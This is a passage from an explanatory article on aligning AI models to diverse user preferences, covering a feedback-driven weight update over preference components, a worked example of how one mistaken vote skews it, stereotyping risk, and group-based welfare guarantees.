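where $L_k$ is the negative log-probability that the component gives to the observed choice, and $\tau$ here is a constant that controls the speed of the update. With $\tau = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. They then train a network to predict the weights from the prompt and other context, such as instructions or information about the user, so that it can handle new contexts without new feedback.

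This use doesn't require the components to be groups, and Shen and colleagues' weights would be poor estimates of group sizes anyway, because a training penalty pushes them towards equality. But it assumes that some blend of the components suits the user and that the feedback is reliable. Suppose a component that prefers response 1 starts with a weight of 0.6, one that prefers response 2 starts with 0.4, and each chooses its preferred response 88% of the time. After a single vote for response 2, the smaller component's weight rises to 0.83, even if the vote was a mistake. The mistake wouldn't matter to a user who is indifferent between the responses, but one who prefers response 1 would get worse answers until further feedback corrected it. Predicting weights from context also assumes that people in similar contexts want similar things, which could lead to stereotyping if the context includes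 demographics.

Developers can also name in advance the groups they want to protect, instead of inferring them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) aims to give every such group welfare comparable to what it would get from its own best fixed random mix of responses, even when groups overlap. This protection depends on choosing the right groups. A list based on age and country would have missed the two clusters that Sorensen and colleagues found in judgments of toxic conversations, which cut across every demographic group.
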